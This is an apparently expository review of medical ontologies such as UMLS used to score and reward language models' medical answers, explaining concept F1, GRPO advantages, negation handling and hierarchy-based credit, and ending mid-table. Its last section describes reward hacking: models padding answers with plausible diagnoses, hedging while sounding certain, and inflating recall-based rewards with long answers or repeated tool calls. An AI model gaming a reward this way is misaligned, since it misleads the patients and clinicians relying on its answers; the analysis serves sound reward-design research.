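# Medical ontologies such as UMLS as reward and verification signals for factual accuracy in language models

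## Medical vocabularies, entity linking and how a concept score becomes a reward

A medical ontology is an organised vocabulary of diseases, drugs, procedures and body parts, with the names people use for each and the relations between them. The US National Library of Medicine maintains the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which joins many such vocabularies into one. UMLS was designed to let hospital records, billing systems and literature databases exchange information, but researchers now also use it to score language models' answers to medical questions. Software extracts the medical concepts from a model's answer and from an answer already taken as correct, then measures how far the two lists agree. It is still unclear whether sharing concepts with a correct answer is good evidence of being correct, and how training a model to share them changes the model.

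Such a method is attractive because medical answers are hard to grade by program. "Heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and "MI" name the same event, but a program that compares letters treats them as three different answers. A useful score has to treat them as the same answer while still detecting when one substituted word makes an answer dangerous. Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, give the example of a model that answers "warfarin" when the correct answer is "heparin". Both drugs slow blood clotting, so the model has the right drug class. But heparin works almost at once when injected into a vein, while warfarin tablets take days, and a patient who needs one cannot simply be given the other.

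### What UMLS contains

UMLS dates from 1990 and has three parts, according to *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues, 2026), a review of 25 systems that use UMLS for medical question answering. The Metathesaurus holds concepts and their names. The Semantic Network holds a small set of broad categories. The SPECIALIST Lexicon records spellings and word forms, so that software can recognise "infarcts" as the plural of "infarct".

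The unit of the Metathesaurus is the concept, which the National Library of Medicine defines in its *UMLS Reference Manual* (2009): "A concept is a meaning." Each concept has a Concept Unique Identifier, or CUI, which consists of the letter C and seven digits. The digits are arbitrary, so they don't indicate whether the concept is a drug or a disease. All names for the same meaning share one CUI. For example, "Myocardial Infarction", "Infarction of heart", "Heart attack" and "Cardiovascular stroke" come from different vocabularies but share the CUI C0027051 (Zheng, Abeysinghe and Cui, 2021, *Identification of missing concepts in biomedical terminologies using sequence-based formal concept analysis*). Concepts with different meanings, such as heparin and warfarin, have separate CUIs.

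Those vocabularies, which the Library calls source vocabularies, supply nearly all the concepts. SNOMED CT is a terminology for patient records. Its code for a heart attack is 22298006, which MedGen, a US government database of medical conditions, lists beside the CUI in its entry *Myocardial infarction*. RxNorm covers drugs, MeSH is for indexing medical literature, and LOINC is for exchanging laboratory data. A developer can load all of them or only some, and the choice limits what the software can recognise. Zeng and colleagues point out that recognising drug names and dosages requires RxNorm or a similar drug database.

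The May 2026 release of UMLS contains about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million unique names from 195 source vocabularies, or roughly five names per concept, counting names in every language (*UMLS 2026AA Release Available*, NLM Technical Bulletin, 2026).

Trained editors judge whether names from different vocabularies mean the same thing, which the National Library of Medicine concedes in its manual "is not an exact science". When the editors find that two concept identifiers (CUIs) have the same meaning, they keep one and retire the other. Anyone comparing two answers therefore needs to process both with the same UMLS release.

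One name can also have several meanings. "Cold" is a temperature in one source vocabulary and the common cold in another, and "COLD" abbreviates "chronic obstructive lung disease". The Metathesaurus keeps all three concepts and attaches the string to each. When two vocabularies place a concept in different hierarchies, it also records both. For this reason, according to the manual, the Metathesaurus is not a single ontology with one consistent view of medicine, though researchers often call it an ontology.

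Every concept also has at least one semantic type, a broad category from the Semantic Network. Myocardial infarction, for example, is a "Disease or Syndrome". Other types include "Pharmacologic Substance", "Sign or Symptom" and "Therapeutic or Preventive Procedure". The network is meant to cover everything in the vocabularies, so it also has types such as "Fish" and "Professional Society". The National Library of Medicine currently lists 127 types, though its older pages list 133 or 135. The Library also sorts the types into coarser semantic groups for uses that need fewer categories.

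UMLS also records relations between concepts. The manual's examples are a drug and its class (penicillin and antibiotics) and an infection and the bacterium that causes it. Every relation has a general label such as "broader" or "child of", and about a quarter also have a more exact one. Zeng and colleagues counted 1,037 of these exact labels in the November 2025 release. Treating concepts as points and relations as arrows between them gives a knowledge graph. *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (Dedhia, Kansal and Jha, 2025) gives examples of a single step in such a graph, "aspirin, may treat, myocardial infarction", and of a longer path from diabetes through kidney disease to anaemia. The basic concept score doesn't use relations, only the names, the CUIs and, in some versions, the semantic types.

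### From two texts to a number

Suppose the reference answer, which is taken as correct, is "Myocardial infarction: give aspirin and heparin." A model answers, "The patient is having a heart attack. Start aspirin, warfarin and metoprolol." Metoprolol is a drug that slows the heart. Four steps turn this pair of answers into a score.

Software called an entity linker, commonly scispaCy or MetaMap, first finds the medical terms. It has to decide where each term starts and stops, because terms nest: "acute myocardial infarction" contains "myocardial infarction", which contains "infarction". A usual rule is to keep the longest match, as Zeng and colleagues did when they counted the concepts that linkers find in exam questions.

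The linker then looks up each term in UMLS and assigns it a CUI. This is easy for "heart attack", but "cold" has several candidates, so the linker ranks them and the scoring program usually takes the top one. Linkers make mistakes at both steps, and an error in either text directly affects the score.

An optional third step filters the concepts by semantic type. UMLS contains concepts for many ordinary words, so without a filter, "patient" or "day" appearing in both answers would count as medical agreement. Zeng and colleagues found that unfiltered MetaMap returned an average of 116.5 concepts for exam questions about 117 words long, or nearly one concept per word. A filter might keep only diseases, drugs, symptoms and procedures, but UMLS does not always categorize concepts as a doctor would expect. For example, the UMLS manual gives atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, the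 types "Pathologic Function" and "Finding", so a filter that kept only "Disease or Syndrome" would drop it.

What remains is a set of CUIs for each text. In a set, order and repetition have no effect; an answer that mentions aspirin five times contains the aspirin concept once. With names in place of codes, the example gives:

- Reference: {myocardial infarction, aspirin, heparin}
- Model: {myocardial infarction, aspirin, warfarin, metoprolol}

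The last step compares the sets. Call the model's set A and the reference set R, and write |A| for the number of concepts in A and |A ∩ R| for the number that A and R share. Then

- precision = |A ∩ R| / |A|, the share of the model's concepts that also occur in the reference;
- recall = |A ∩ R| / |R|, the share of the reference's concepts that the model named;
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2|A ∩ R| / (|A| + |R|).

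The two sets share myocardial infarction and aspirin. Precision is 2/4, or 0.50, recall is 2/3, or about 0.67, and F1 is 4/7, or about 0.57. The change from "myocardial infarction" to "heart attack" did not lower the score. Naming warfarin instead of heparin lowered recall because heparin was missing, and precision because warfarin was extra.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. An answer that named thirty concepts, including all three in the reference, would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.18. If the linker finds no concepts in the model's answer but some in the reference, F1 is zero. If it finds none in either, the formula divides zero by zero and the programmer has to choose a value.

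### Three uses of the same score

Researchers use concept scores for quite different purposes, and evidence that a score works well for one purpose may have little bearing on the others.

To use the concept score as a metric, a researcher runs two models on the same few hundred questions, averages the concept F1 of each, and reports which is higher. This does not change the models. Errors in scoring single answers matter less here, provided they do not favour one model over the other.

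When the score, or something like it, is used to check a finished answer, it has to flag doubtful statements before anyone relies on them, so errors on single answers matter a great deal. A new question from a doctor or patient also has no reference answer, so the software has to compare the model's concepts with something else, such as the patient's record, a retrieved document or the relations stored in UMLS.

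When concept F1 is used as a reward, the reference answers are again available because they come with the training questions. But training now changes the model to increase the score, so anything that raises it becomes more frequent in the model's answers, whether or not the researcher intended it.

### Supervised fine-tuning and its loss

The usual way to adapt a language model to medicine is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it further on example answers. Dedhia and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 24,000 medical questions with worked solutions. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing one. Given a question and the reference answer so far, SFT adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the next token in the reference. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is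 the negative logarithm of that probability.

The loss depends only on the probability the model gives the reference token. If the reference continues with "heparin" and the model gives that token a probability of 0.3, the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. The loss is the same whether the other 0.7 went to "warfarin", a different drug, or to "unfractionated", the start of a longer name for the right one. Tanna and Jindal similarly complain that the loss does not distinguish "consider an anticoagulant", which is vague, from "warfarin", which is wrong.

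### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

In reinforcement learning, the model answers a question, a program gives the whole answer a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Any program that returns a number can supply the reward. Training does not need to calculate how a small change in the model's weights would alter the linker's output, so ordinary software such as scispaCy can do the entity linking.

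A raw reward is hard to interpret, because questions differ in difficulty. A concept F1 of 0.6 might be excellent on one question and poor on another. Some methods train a second network to predict what reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, avoids the second network by having the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and comparing the answers with each other. The result for each answer is its advantage:

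advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

The standard deviation measures the spread of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Tanna and Jindal use this formula with four answers per question. For the earlier reference (myocardial infarction, aspirin, heparin), four sampled answers might score as follows.

| Sampled answer | Shared concepts | Concept F1 | Advantage |
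| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Heart attack. Give aspirin and heparin." | 3 of 3 named | 1.00 | +1.35 |
| "Heart attack. Give aspirin." | 2 of 2 named | 0.80 | +0.47 |
| "Heart attack. Start aspirin, warfarin and metoprolol." | 2 of 4 named | 0.57 | −0.53 |
| "Pulmonary embolism. Give heparin." | 1 of 2 named | 0.40 | −1.29 |

The mean reward is 0.69 and the standard deviation 0.227. For the top answer that gives (1.00 − 0.69) / 0.227, or about 1.35. (This standard deviation divides by four, the size of the group. Some programs divide by three, which shrinks all four advantages by about 13 percent and leaves their order and signs alone.)

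Training then raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers that of the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The same advantage applies to the whole answer, so in the third row "heart attack" and "aspirin" become less likely along with "warfarin", even though the first two match the reference. Training distinguishes the useful words from the rest only over many questions and samples. To keep the model from changing too fast, training limits how much any one update can gain from shifting a token's probability, and it penalizes the model for drifting away from what it was before training.

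The advantage is relative, so if all four answers in a group are equally good or equally bad, the model learns nothing about which to prefer. Each reward equals the mean, and every advantage is zero. A graded score is useful partly because it makes such ties less likely. Exact match gives 1 to an answer identical to the reference and 0 to any other, so all four answers in the table would score zero, including the perfect one, which says "heart attack" where the reference says "myocardial infarction".

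### Why medicine has no test to run

In mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from an automatic check, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program can compare a final number with the known solution, a proof checker can check a formal proof line by line, and a computer can run the model's code on test inputs and check the outputs. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The check accepts any route to a right result, so two programs with no line in common can both pass the tests.

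Nothing comparable exists for most clinical questions. Tanna and Jindal ask whether ceftriaxone is the right antibiotic to start for suspected meningitis before the laboratory has identified the bacterium. No program can run that answer and observe the outcome. Doctors judge it from the patient's age and allergies, which bacteria are common and which drugs they resist, and trials and guidelines that change. A program can grade a multiple-choice exam by comparing the chosen letter with the key. This works because the examiners have already made the medical judgement and limited the possible answers to a handful. Once the model writes its answer in its own words, the program must again decide whether two texts mean the same thing.

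Rewards can also come from human preferences, where people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and a model learns from their choices. Tanna and Jindal object that a correct and a nearly correct clinical answer may differ by a single drug name, and that pairs built from randomly chosen wrong answers do not capture this contrast. A second language model can also grade each answer, but its errors then become part of the reward.

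Their own proposal is to use concept F1 as a "soft verifier". It resembles the checks in mathematics and programming in that it follows a fixed formula and relies on a vocabulary that outsiders maintain, but it returns a degree of agreement instead of a pass or fail. It also compares the concepts in two texts rather than testing the answer directly, as a unit test does by running the model's program. All the medical knowledge about which treatment is right therefore comes from whoever wrote the reference answer.

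## What concept matching credits and misses, compared with exact matching

Some strengths and weaknesses of concept matching follow from the formula alone. To isolate them, we assume the entity linker makes no mistakes and the semantic filter keeps only drugs and disorders. A doctor asks what to give first to a patient with a pulmonary embolism (PE), a blood clot stuck in a lung artery. The reference answer is "heparin for pulmonary embolism", so the reference set is {heparin, pulmonary embolism}.

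The table scores eight possible answers. Token F1 applies the same formula to words, here ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles such as "an".

| Answer | Good answer? | Exact match | Token F1 | Concept F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| heparin for pulmonary embolism | yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| heparin for PE | yes | 0 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| warfarin for pulmonary embolism | no, wrong drug | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
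| an anticoagulant for pulmonary embolism | vague | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| pulmonary embolism caused by heparin | no | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| no heparin for pulmonary embolism | no | 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| heparin 50,000 units for pulmonary embolism | no, overdose | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| heparin for pulmonary embolism; alteplase if shock; watch for thrombocytopenia | yes | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

A usual initial dose of heparin is about 5,000 units, so 50,000 is a tenfold error. "Pulmonary embolism caused by heparin" can happen, because a rare immune reaction to heparin produces clots, and doctors then have to stop the drug. The last answer is arguably the most useful of the eight. Alteplase dissolves clots and is an option when an embolism causes shock. Thrombocytopenia, a shortage of platelets, is a known side effect of heparin.

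Exact match accepts only the first answer. It wrongly rejects "heparin for PE" and the fuller answer at the bottom, but it never accepts a wrong answer, because any text identical to a correct reference is correct. Concept F1 fixes the "PE" error but gives full marks to three wrong answers. When concept F1 is used as a metric, this flaw affects scores only as often as models happen to make such mistakes, but when it is used as a reward, nothing in training discourages models from making them.

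Token F1 ranks the answers worst. It scores the answer with the wrong drug (0.75) above the correct answer with an abbreviation (0.57), and scores "no heparin" (0.89) above everything except the reference itself. It weights every word equally, so adding "no" lowers the score less than writing "PE" instead of "pulmonary embolism".

### How much partial credit is worth

Concept F1 also gives partial credit, which Tanna and Jindal wanted for open-ended answers that name the right drug inside a longer sentence. But the amount of credit depends on the length of the reference as well as the error.

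If an answer replaces one of the reference's n concepts with a wrong one, its F1 is (n − 1)/n, so the penalty shrinks as the reference gets longer, however dangerous the error is. If the answer instead includes all n concepts and adds k others, its F1 is 2n/(2n + k). With two reference concepts, one wrong drug gives 0.50 and three harmless additions give 0.57. With ten, one wrong drug gives 0.90 and three harmless additions give 0.87, so the answer with the wrong drug scores higher.

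Concept F1 also gives "warfarin" and "an anticoagulant" the same score when the correct answer is "heparin", because neither matches it. Like the fine-tuning loss that Tanna and Jindal criticise, it does not separate a vague answer from a wrong one.

The National Library of Medicine's *Warfarin* entry lists pulmonary embolism among the conditions the drug treats. Warfarin is the wrong answer here only because the doctor asked what to give first. Concept F1 compares a model's answer with the reference answer without using the question, so it relies on the reference to reflect what the doctor asked.

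### Brand names are often separate concepts

Synonym matching works less well for drugs than the "heart attack" example suggests, because RxNorm, the drug vocabulary within UMLS, treats a brand name and its ingredient as separate concepts with different codes. The National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Overview* classes "Prozac" as a brand name and "fluoxetine", the drug in it, as an ingredient. Acetaminophen (paracetamol) has the RxNorm code 161 in Find-A-Code's *Acetaminophen LP14712-1*, while Tylenol, a brand of it, has the code 202433 in HL7 International's *Adverse Event Clinical Research*, a guide to exchanging trial data.

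UMLS generally treats a brand-name drug and its ingredient as separate concepts, so if the reference is "acetaminophen" and the model answers "Tylenol", the two concept sets don't overlap and concept F1 is zero. MeSH, however, lists Coumadin, a brand of warfarin, among the terms for warfarin. Such mismatches are not rare, since the National Library of Medicine counts 11,431 brand names and 14,171 ingredient names in RxNorm. RxNorm even has separate concepts for a drug and its salt, such as fluoxetine and fluoxetine hydrochloride.

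A plain comparison of CUIs doesn't match a branded drug to its generic ingredients, but this is easy to fix. According to the National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Technical Documentation*, RxNorm records which branded product is a "tradename of" which generic one. A program can follow these links to replace each brand with its ingredients before comparing the sets of CUIs.

### Information that a set of concepts leaves out

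Three wrong answers got full marks because turning a text into a set of drugs and disorders deletes everything the text said about them. In each row below, the two statements produce the same set under the assumptions above, so either would score 1.00 against the other.

| What differs | One statement | Another with the same concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | pneumonia | no pneumonia |
| Direction of a relation | heparin for pulmonary embolism | pulmonary embolism caused by heparin |
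| Dose | heparin 5,000 units | heparin 50,000 units |
| Number | a 2% risk of stroke | a 20% risk of stroke |
| Time | a stroke this morning | a stroke ten years ago |
| Body side | a fracture of the left wrist | a fracture of the right wrist |
| Severity | a small pleural effusion | a large pleural effusion |
| Certainty | pneumonia | possible pneumonia |
| Person | the patient has diabetes | the patient's mother has diabetes |
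| Order | heparin, then warfarin | warfarin, then heparin |

False statements like these are easy to produce in bulk. *NAST* (2026), a project on medical models that process images and text, did so with chest X-ray reports. It stored each finding as a condition with its presence, location and severity, then changed exactly one of those three attributes. The named condition stayed the same, so a score that counted only conditions would give every false statement full marks.

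Whether an answer is right often depends on negation, timing, and whether the record refers to the patient or a relative. For this reason, Stinard (2026) wrote 400 questions for *ClinicalBench* that test these details in the records of 43 hospital patients.

*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of simulated conversations between patients and a diagnosing model, whose design takes the limits of a CUI into account. Each symptom has a CUI and separate fields for onset, duration, body region and severity, and each medicine has a CUI and a dosage field.

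Two rows of the table have exceptions because UMLS includes some more specific concepts. As Chouayfati and colleagues illustrate, ICD-10-CM, the American version of the International Classification of Diseases, has a code for a fracture of the lower end of the *right* radius, a forearm bone. The equivalent code in the international version does not specify a side. RxNorm has separate concepts for "Naproxen 250 MG" and "Naproxen".

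If the linker maps the text to these finer concepts, a wrong side or strength changes the CUI. But then "Naproxen 250 MG" and "Naproxen 500 MG" match no better than naproxen and penicillin, so a wrong strength, which would otherwise not affect the score, lowers it as much as a wrong drug. Tablet strength also differs from dose, since two 250 mg tablets contain as much naproxen as one 500 mg tablet.

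Concept matching cannot score answers that contain no medical concept, though exact matching can. The answers in PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, are "yes", "no" and "maybe", so Zeng and colleagues left it out of their count of concepts in answer options.

### Exact match and word overlap as rewards

Researchers who train medical models without a vocabulary such as UMLS also have to choose between strict and lenient matching. In *Med-U1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, calculations and open questions. For the open questions they tried BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the short runs of words two texts share, but it scored short, correct answers too low. In their example, the reference answer was a full sentence saying that a fetus at term weighs about six times as much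 as the placenta, a ratio of 6:1. The model gave only the ratio (which the paper prints as "6:01"), and BLEU scored it 0.01.

Instead of BLEU, the reward used the average of an exact match score and ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. An answer earned +1 if the average passed 50 out of 100 and −1 otherwise, which turned the graded score back into a pass or fail.

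The 6:1 example is a better argument against BLEU than for BLEU's replacement. A correct one-word answer shares only one word with the 20-word reference, so it gets a ROUGE-L of about 0.10 and a strict exact-match score of zero.

Zhang and colleagues' "exact match" cannot be strict exact match, though. A text identical to its reference has a perfect ROUGE-L, so a model's average ROUGE-L can never fall below its average strict exact match. Yet their 3-billion-parameter model scored 69.80 on exact match and 39.69 on ROUGE-L. They describe their exact match score as a word-level match that takes continuous values, which makes it closer to token overlap than to exact match as defined here.

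They also compared three versions of the reward:

| Reward in training | ROUGE-L on test questions | "Exact match" on test questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-L only | 40.32 | 61.46 |
| "Exact match" only | 24.06 | 61.75 |
| Average of both | 39.69 | 69.80 |

Training on exact match alone barely improved exact match compared with training on ROUGE-L, and it lowered ROUGE-L by 16 points. Zhang and colleagues think the model overfitted to a small group of short reference answers. The mixture of the two rewards looks clearly best on these measures, but the models were also trained on them, so the comparison doesn't establish which model gave more medically correct answers. Zhang and colleagues call for rewards with a firmer clinical basis.

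Concept matching would not have credited the 6:1 answer either. If the filter keeps only drugs and disorders, neither text contains a concept, so the score is undefined. If the filter also admits "fetus" and "placenta", the bare answer "6:1" scores zero because it names neither. A full sentence with the ratio reversed to 1:6 scores 1.00, because UMLS can be used to identify the things a number describes but not to check whether the number is right.

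For calculation questions, Zhang and colleagues count an answer as correct if it lies between a lower and an upper limit or, for some durations and dates, if its characters match the reference. This is a much better check than any overlap score, but it works only when the answer is one value in a known format. To check a paragraph of advice this way, software would first have to find each dose and match it to the right drug.

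### Labelling negation and certainty

One fix is to label each concept as present or absent before comparing the sets. "No heparin for pulmonary embolism" becomes {(heparin, absent), (pulmonary embolism, present)}. The reference labels both concepts as present, so the sets share one pair out of two, and F1 falls from 1.00 to 0.50.

The best-known tool for detecting negation, NegEx, looks for trigger phrases such as "no" and "denies" and marks nearby medical terms as negated. It has been in use for over two decades, with uneven results. *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* reviews the early tests. On hospital discharge summaries, 84.5% of the terms NegEx marked as negated really were, and it found 82.4% of all negated terms. On pathology reports, the share of correct marks ranged from 84% down to 19%, depending on the section of the report. *Negation's Not Solved* (2014) similarly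 concluded that developers can easily tune a negation detector to a given collection of texts, but it may not work well on another.

ConText, an extension of NegEx, detects negation and also marks conditions as hypothetical, past, or belonging to someone else (*Negation and uncertainty detection in clinical texts written in Spanish*). In *Beyond Negation Detection*, Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025) compared newer systems on a standard set of 12,592 labelled mentions from patient records, about a fifth of them negated. Their best system scored 0.975 out of 1 on absent conditions, compared with 0.897 for NegEx.

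Kocaman and colleagues found that no system they compared scored above 0.79 on "possible" conditions or above 0.60 on "conditional" ones, such as breathlessness that occurs only on stairs. They tested on only one dataset, and they work for John Snow Labs, which supplies several of the systems.

Status labels can improve answers. Stinard added them, along with time tags, to the facts in patients' records and chose which facts to retrieve based on the type of question. This improved the answers by 24 percentage points, as judged by a majority vote of three physicians. But Stinard was one of the three, and the improvement includes the effect of the retrieval method as well as the labels.

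Whether the tools would work on a model's medical advice is less clear. Developers built them for records, where "patient denies nausea" is a typical sentence. Advice rules out drugs with other phrases, such as "avoid heparin" or "heparin is contraindicated". *Negation's Not Solved* reports that NegEx was designed for findings and diseases, a scope that would exclude heparin. Even if the tools labeled every negation correctly, "no heparin" would score 0.50, the same as "warfarin", and the dose error and the reversed relation would still score 1.00.

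### Partial credit for near misses

Another fix uses the hierarchies in medical vocabularies to give near misses more credit than distant errors. *H-DDx* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) scores lists of possible diagnoses this way, using ICD-10, which divides diseases into chapters, then sections, categories and subcategories. It adds to each diagnosis every broader group that contains it, then computes precision, recall and F1 on the enlarged sets.

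Bronchiectasis, a permanent widening of the airways, has the code J47, and bronchitis has the code J40. Compared as single concepts, they don't match, so plain F1 is zero. But they belong to the same section and chapter. When the program adds the section and chapter to each code's set, each set has three members, two of which are shared, so F1 rises to 0.67. Migraine is in a different chapter and still scores zero against either.

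Lim and colleagues scored 22 language models on 730 synthetic patients this way. The usual measure is whether the right diagnosis appears among a model's five suggestions. MediPhi, a small model with medical training, ranked 20th by that measure and 2nd by the hierarchical score. Lim and colleagues take this as evidence that the usual measure undervalues medically trained models.

In one case from Lim and colleagues, a 48-year-old woman had bronchiectasis. GPT-4o's list of diagnoses included it and scored 0.21, while MediPhi's list left it out and scored 0.57. The reference was a list of five plausible diagnoses, and MediPhi's list had more of the others, including bronchitis, tuberculosis and lung cancer. Lim and colleagues argue that MediPhi's list is more coherent and therefore more useful. It may be, but a score that ranks it so far ahead is not evidence that the model found the right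 diagnosis. Lim and colleagues have not yet tested whether the score tracks clinical usefulness with real patients.

In the heparin example, the same method sensibly ranks a vague answer above a wrong one, but it also gives the wrong one substantial credit. RxNorm includes the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical Classification, which classifies drugs at five levels. Heparin and warfarin share the top three, so warfarin's match with heparin rises from 0 to 0.60, even though concept matching was supposed to catch this substitution. An answer that gives only their shared class scores 0.75.

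The distance between two diagnoses in a hierarchy is a poor guide to the harm of confusing them. ICD-10 puts strokes from a blocked artery and strokes from a burst artery in the same section, yet clot-dissolving drugs, which can save a patient with a blocked artery, can kill one with a burst artery. Chouayfati and colleagues propose measuring diagnostic distance and harm separately. The three tiers of their harm index are recommending a treatment that the true diagnosis rules out, delaying care for an emergency, and omitting critical advice. They have not yet compared models with these measures, and someone would still have to specify which treatments are dangerous for which diagnoses.

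### Matching relations or whole claims

A score must compare the relation as well as the two concepts to distinguish "heparin for pulmonary embolism" from "pulmonary embolism caused by heparin". It can do this by comparing triples. The triple (heparin, treats, pulmonary embolism) does not match (heparin, causes, pulmonary embolism), so the reversed answer's score drops from 1.00 to zero. "Warfarin for pulmonary embolism" also scores zero, losing its partial credit. When the reference contains only one relation, triple matching therefore behaves like exact matching on meanings.

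Software also has to recognise the relation in free text, which is harder than finding the terms. Tanna and Jindal chose not to use relations because a model writes poorly early in training, and they argue that a scoring program often cannot find a path through the UMLS graph between the concepts in such text. They concede that an answer with all the right concepts in a nonsensical order still scores well, and add an LLM judge to compensate. Other researchers have trained models with rewards for relations, but doses, dates and body sides would still need separate fields.

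Checking whole claims avoids having to list such fields in advance. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to split each sentence of an answer into separate claims. A second model then judges each claim true or false, in one version by comparing it with retrieved medical texts. The score is the share of claims judged true. Each claim is still a sentence, so it keeps details such as "no heparin" and "50,000 units", which can then be checked.

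Splitting sentences into claims causes its own errors, which Huang and colleagues catalogue. An older method turned the condition "If the tests are rare or uncommon" into the claim "The tests are rare", and dropped the condition from the advice that followed. Medical advice often depends on a condition, so these errors can turn a correct answer into a false claim. Huang and colleagues' method extracted up to three times as many valid claims as existing methods, but the final score still varied significantly with the splitting method, the reference texts and the language model.

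Checking claims against retrieved articles also treats a claim the articles don't support the same as one they contradict. In one example, a model checked the claim that most surgeons recommend four to eight weeks off heavy work after removal of a wrist cyst. It marked the claim false because the retrieved articles gave no specific recommendation. The score measures only the claims an answer makes, so an answer loses no points for leaving out the most important treatment. Language models now both split answers into claims and judge those claims, so their errors affect the score, which a fixed formula was meant to prevent.

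## How a model can raise a concept score without being right

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. A model can do this without intent, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely regardless of why they scored well. Researchers can work out many of the likely hacks from the reward formula before training.

### Hedging under concept F1

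Suppose a patient is suddenly short of breath and the reference answer is a single diagnosis. The model gives pulmonary embolism a probability of 0.5, pneumonia 0.3 and heart failure 0.2. If it names k diagnoses and one of them is right, recall is 1, precision is 1/k and F1 is 2/(k + 1). If none is right, F1 is zero.

| Diagnoses named | Chance that one is right | F1 if one is right | Average F1 | Average exact match | Average recall |
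| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| embolism | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| embolism, pneumonia | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.80 |
| all three | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |

Under concept F1, the model does best by naming two diagnoses. Exact match never rewards this, because a list of two diagnoses can't be identical to a reference that contains only one.

Concept F1 scores an answer that names two candidates the same way whether the question asks for a diagnosis, where a doctor might welcome a second possibility, or for which drug to inject. It also gives "embolism or pneumonia" the same score as "embolism, not pneumonia", because both name the same two concepts. A model can therefore earn the reward for hedging while sounding certain.

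The general rule takes two lines. Let the reference contain n concepts and the answer k, of which S match on average. The expected F1 is 2S/(k + n). Adding a concept that has a probability p of being in the reference changes this to 2(S + p)/(k + n + 1), which is higher exactly when

p > S/(k + n), or half the current expected F1.

In the example, pneumonia's 0.3 exceeds half of 0.50, so adding it helps. Heart failure's 0.2 is less than half of 0.53, so adding it hurts. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved a closely related result for software that labels documents. If its probabilities are accurate, it maximises F1 by attaching every label whose probability is at least half the best achievable F1.

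When F1 is 0.8, an extra concept needs a 40% chance of being right to raise the score, but when F1 is 0.1 it needs only 5%. Padding is therefore most likely to raise the score early in training and on the questions the model knows least about. If ten diagnoses are equally likely and only one is right, naming one gives an average F1 of 0.10 and naming all ten gives 0.18. Lipton and colleagues show that software with no information about a label maximises F1 by attaching it to everything. In their example of MeSH, which has 26,853 terms, software that maximised F1 averaged over terms would often attach rare terms if it had lost the information needed to recognise them.

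Adding random concepts to an answer doesn't raise F1, because a concept picked at random from the millions in UMLS has almost no chance of being in the reference. The extra concepts that do raise it are plausible ones, which are also the most likely to mislead a reader.

Repeating a concept doesn't change concept F1, because a set counts each concept only once. Still, Tanna and Jindal found that their model learned to pad and repeat early in training, and they added a small penalty to stop it. The early padding is consistent with the threshold rule. Concept F1 can't have caused the repetition, so the cause must have been either the LLM judge that supplied most of their reward or the instability of early training.

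Hedging gains only 0.03 in the three-diagnosis example, and such a small incentive doesn't make F1 a worse reward than exact match overall. *R1-Searcher* (2025) trained models to answer general questions with a search tool and compared the two rewards. F1 led to longer responses but better final results than exact match, which seemed too strict for open-ended questions.

### Scores that only count recall

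Recall never falls when an answer gets longer, so the threshold for adding a concept is zero. In the table, average recall rises from 0.50 to 1.00 as the model names more diagnoses. Any score that measures only how much of the reference appears in the answer has this property. For example, *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (Kansal and Jha, 2026) uses such a score, the coverage of knowledge graph paths, as part of a reward.

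The clearest demonstration comes from chemistry, where *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a model to answer questions by calling software tools and rewarded it for the share of the necessary calls it made. The questions needed 3.15 calls on average, but the model made 18.33, half of them repeats. In 97% of cases it used up its allowance of calls without giving an answer. With three F1 rewards, the number of calls stayed within 0.1 of the number needed.

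The emotion-recognition experiment in *AffectGPT-R1* (2025) is closer to concept matching, because its score also merged synonyms. The model learned to list many emotion words, since synonyms did not affect the score and each new word might match the reference. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports a similar problem with a reward it calls exact match. Its model wrote very long answers to increase the chance of including the right one. Strict exact match can't reward such answers, so the scoring program must have accepted any answer that contained the reference.

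In medicine, the best evidence comes from rubrics, checklists of what a good answer should contain. A language model marks which items an answer satisfies, and the reward is the weighted share of items satisfied. This is recall with checklist items in place of concepts. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on such a reward. They also measured precision, the share of sentences that were necessary and factually correct, and had GPT-5.4 compare each answer with one from the model before this training.

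| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | Average length | Preferred to untrained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 22.6 | 46.6 | 26.3 | 2,432 | – |
| Trained on recall only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 26.4 | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Trained on recall and precision | 32.5 | 53.2 | 37.5 | 3,533 | 68.0% |

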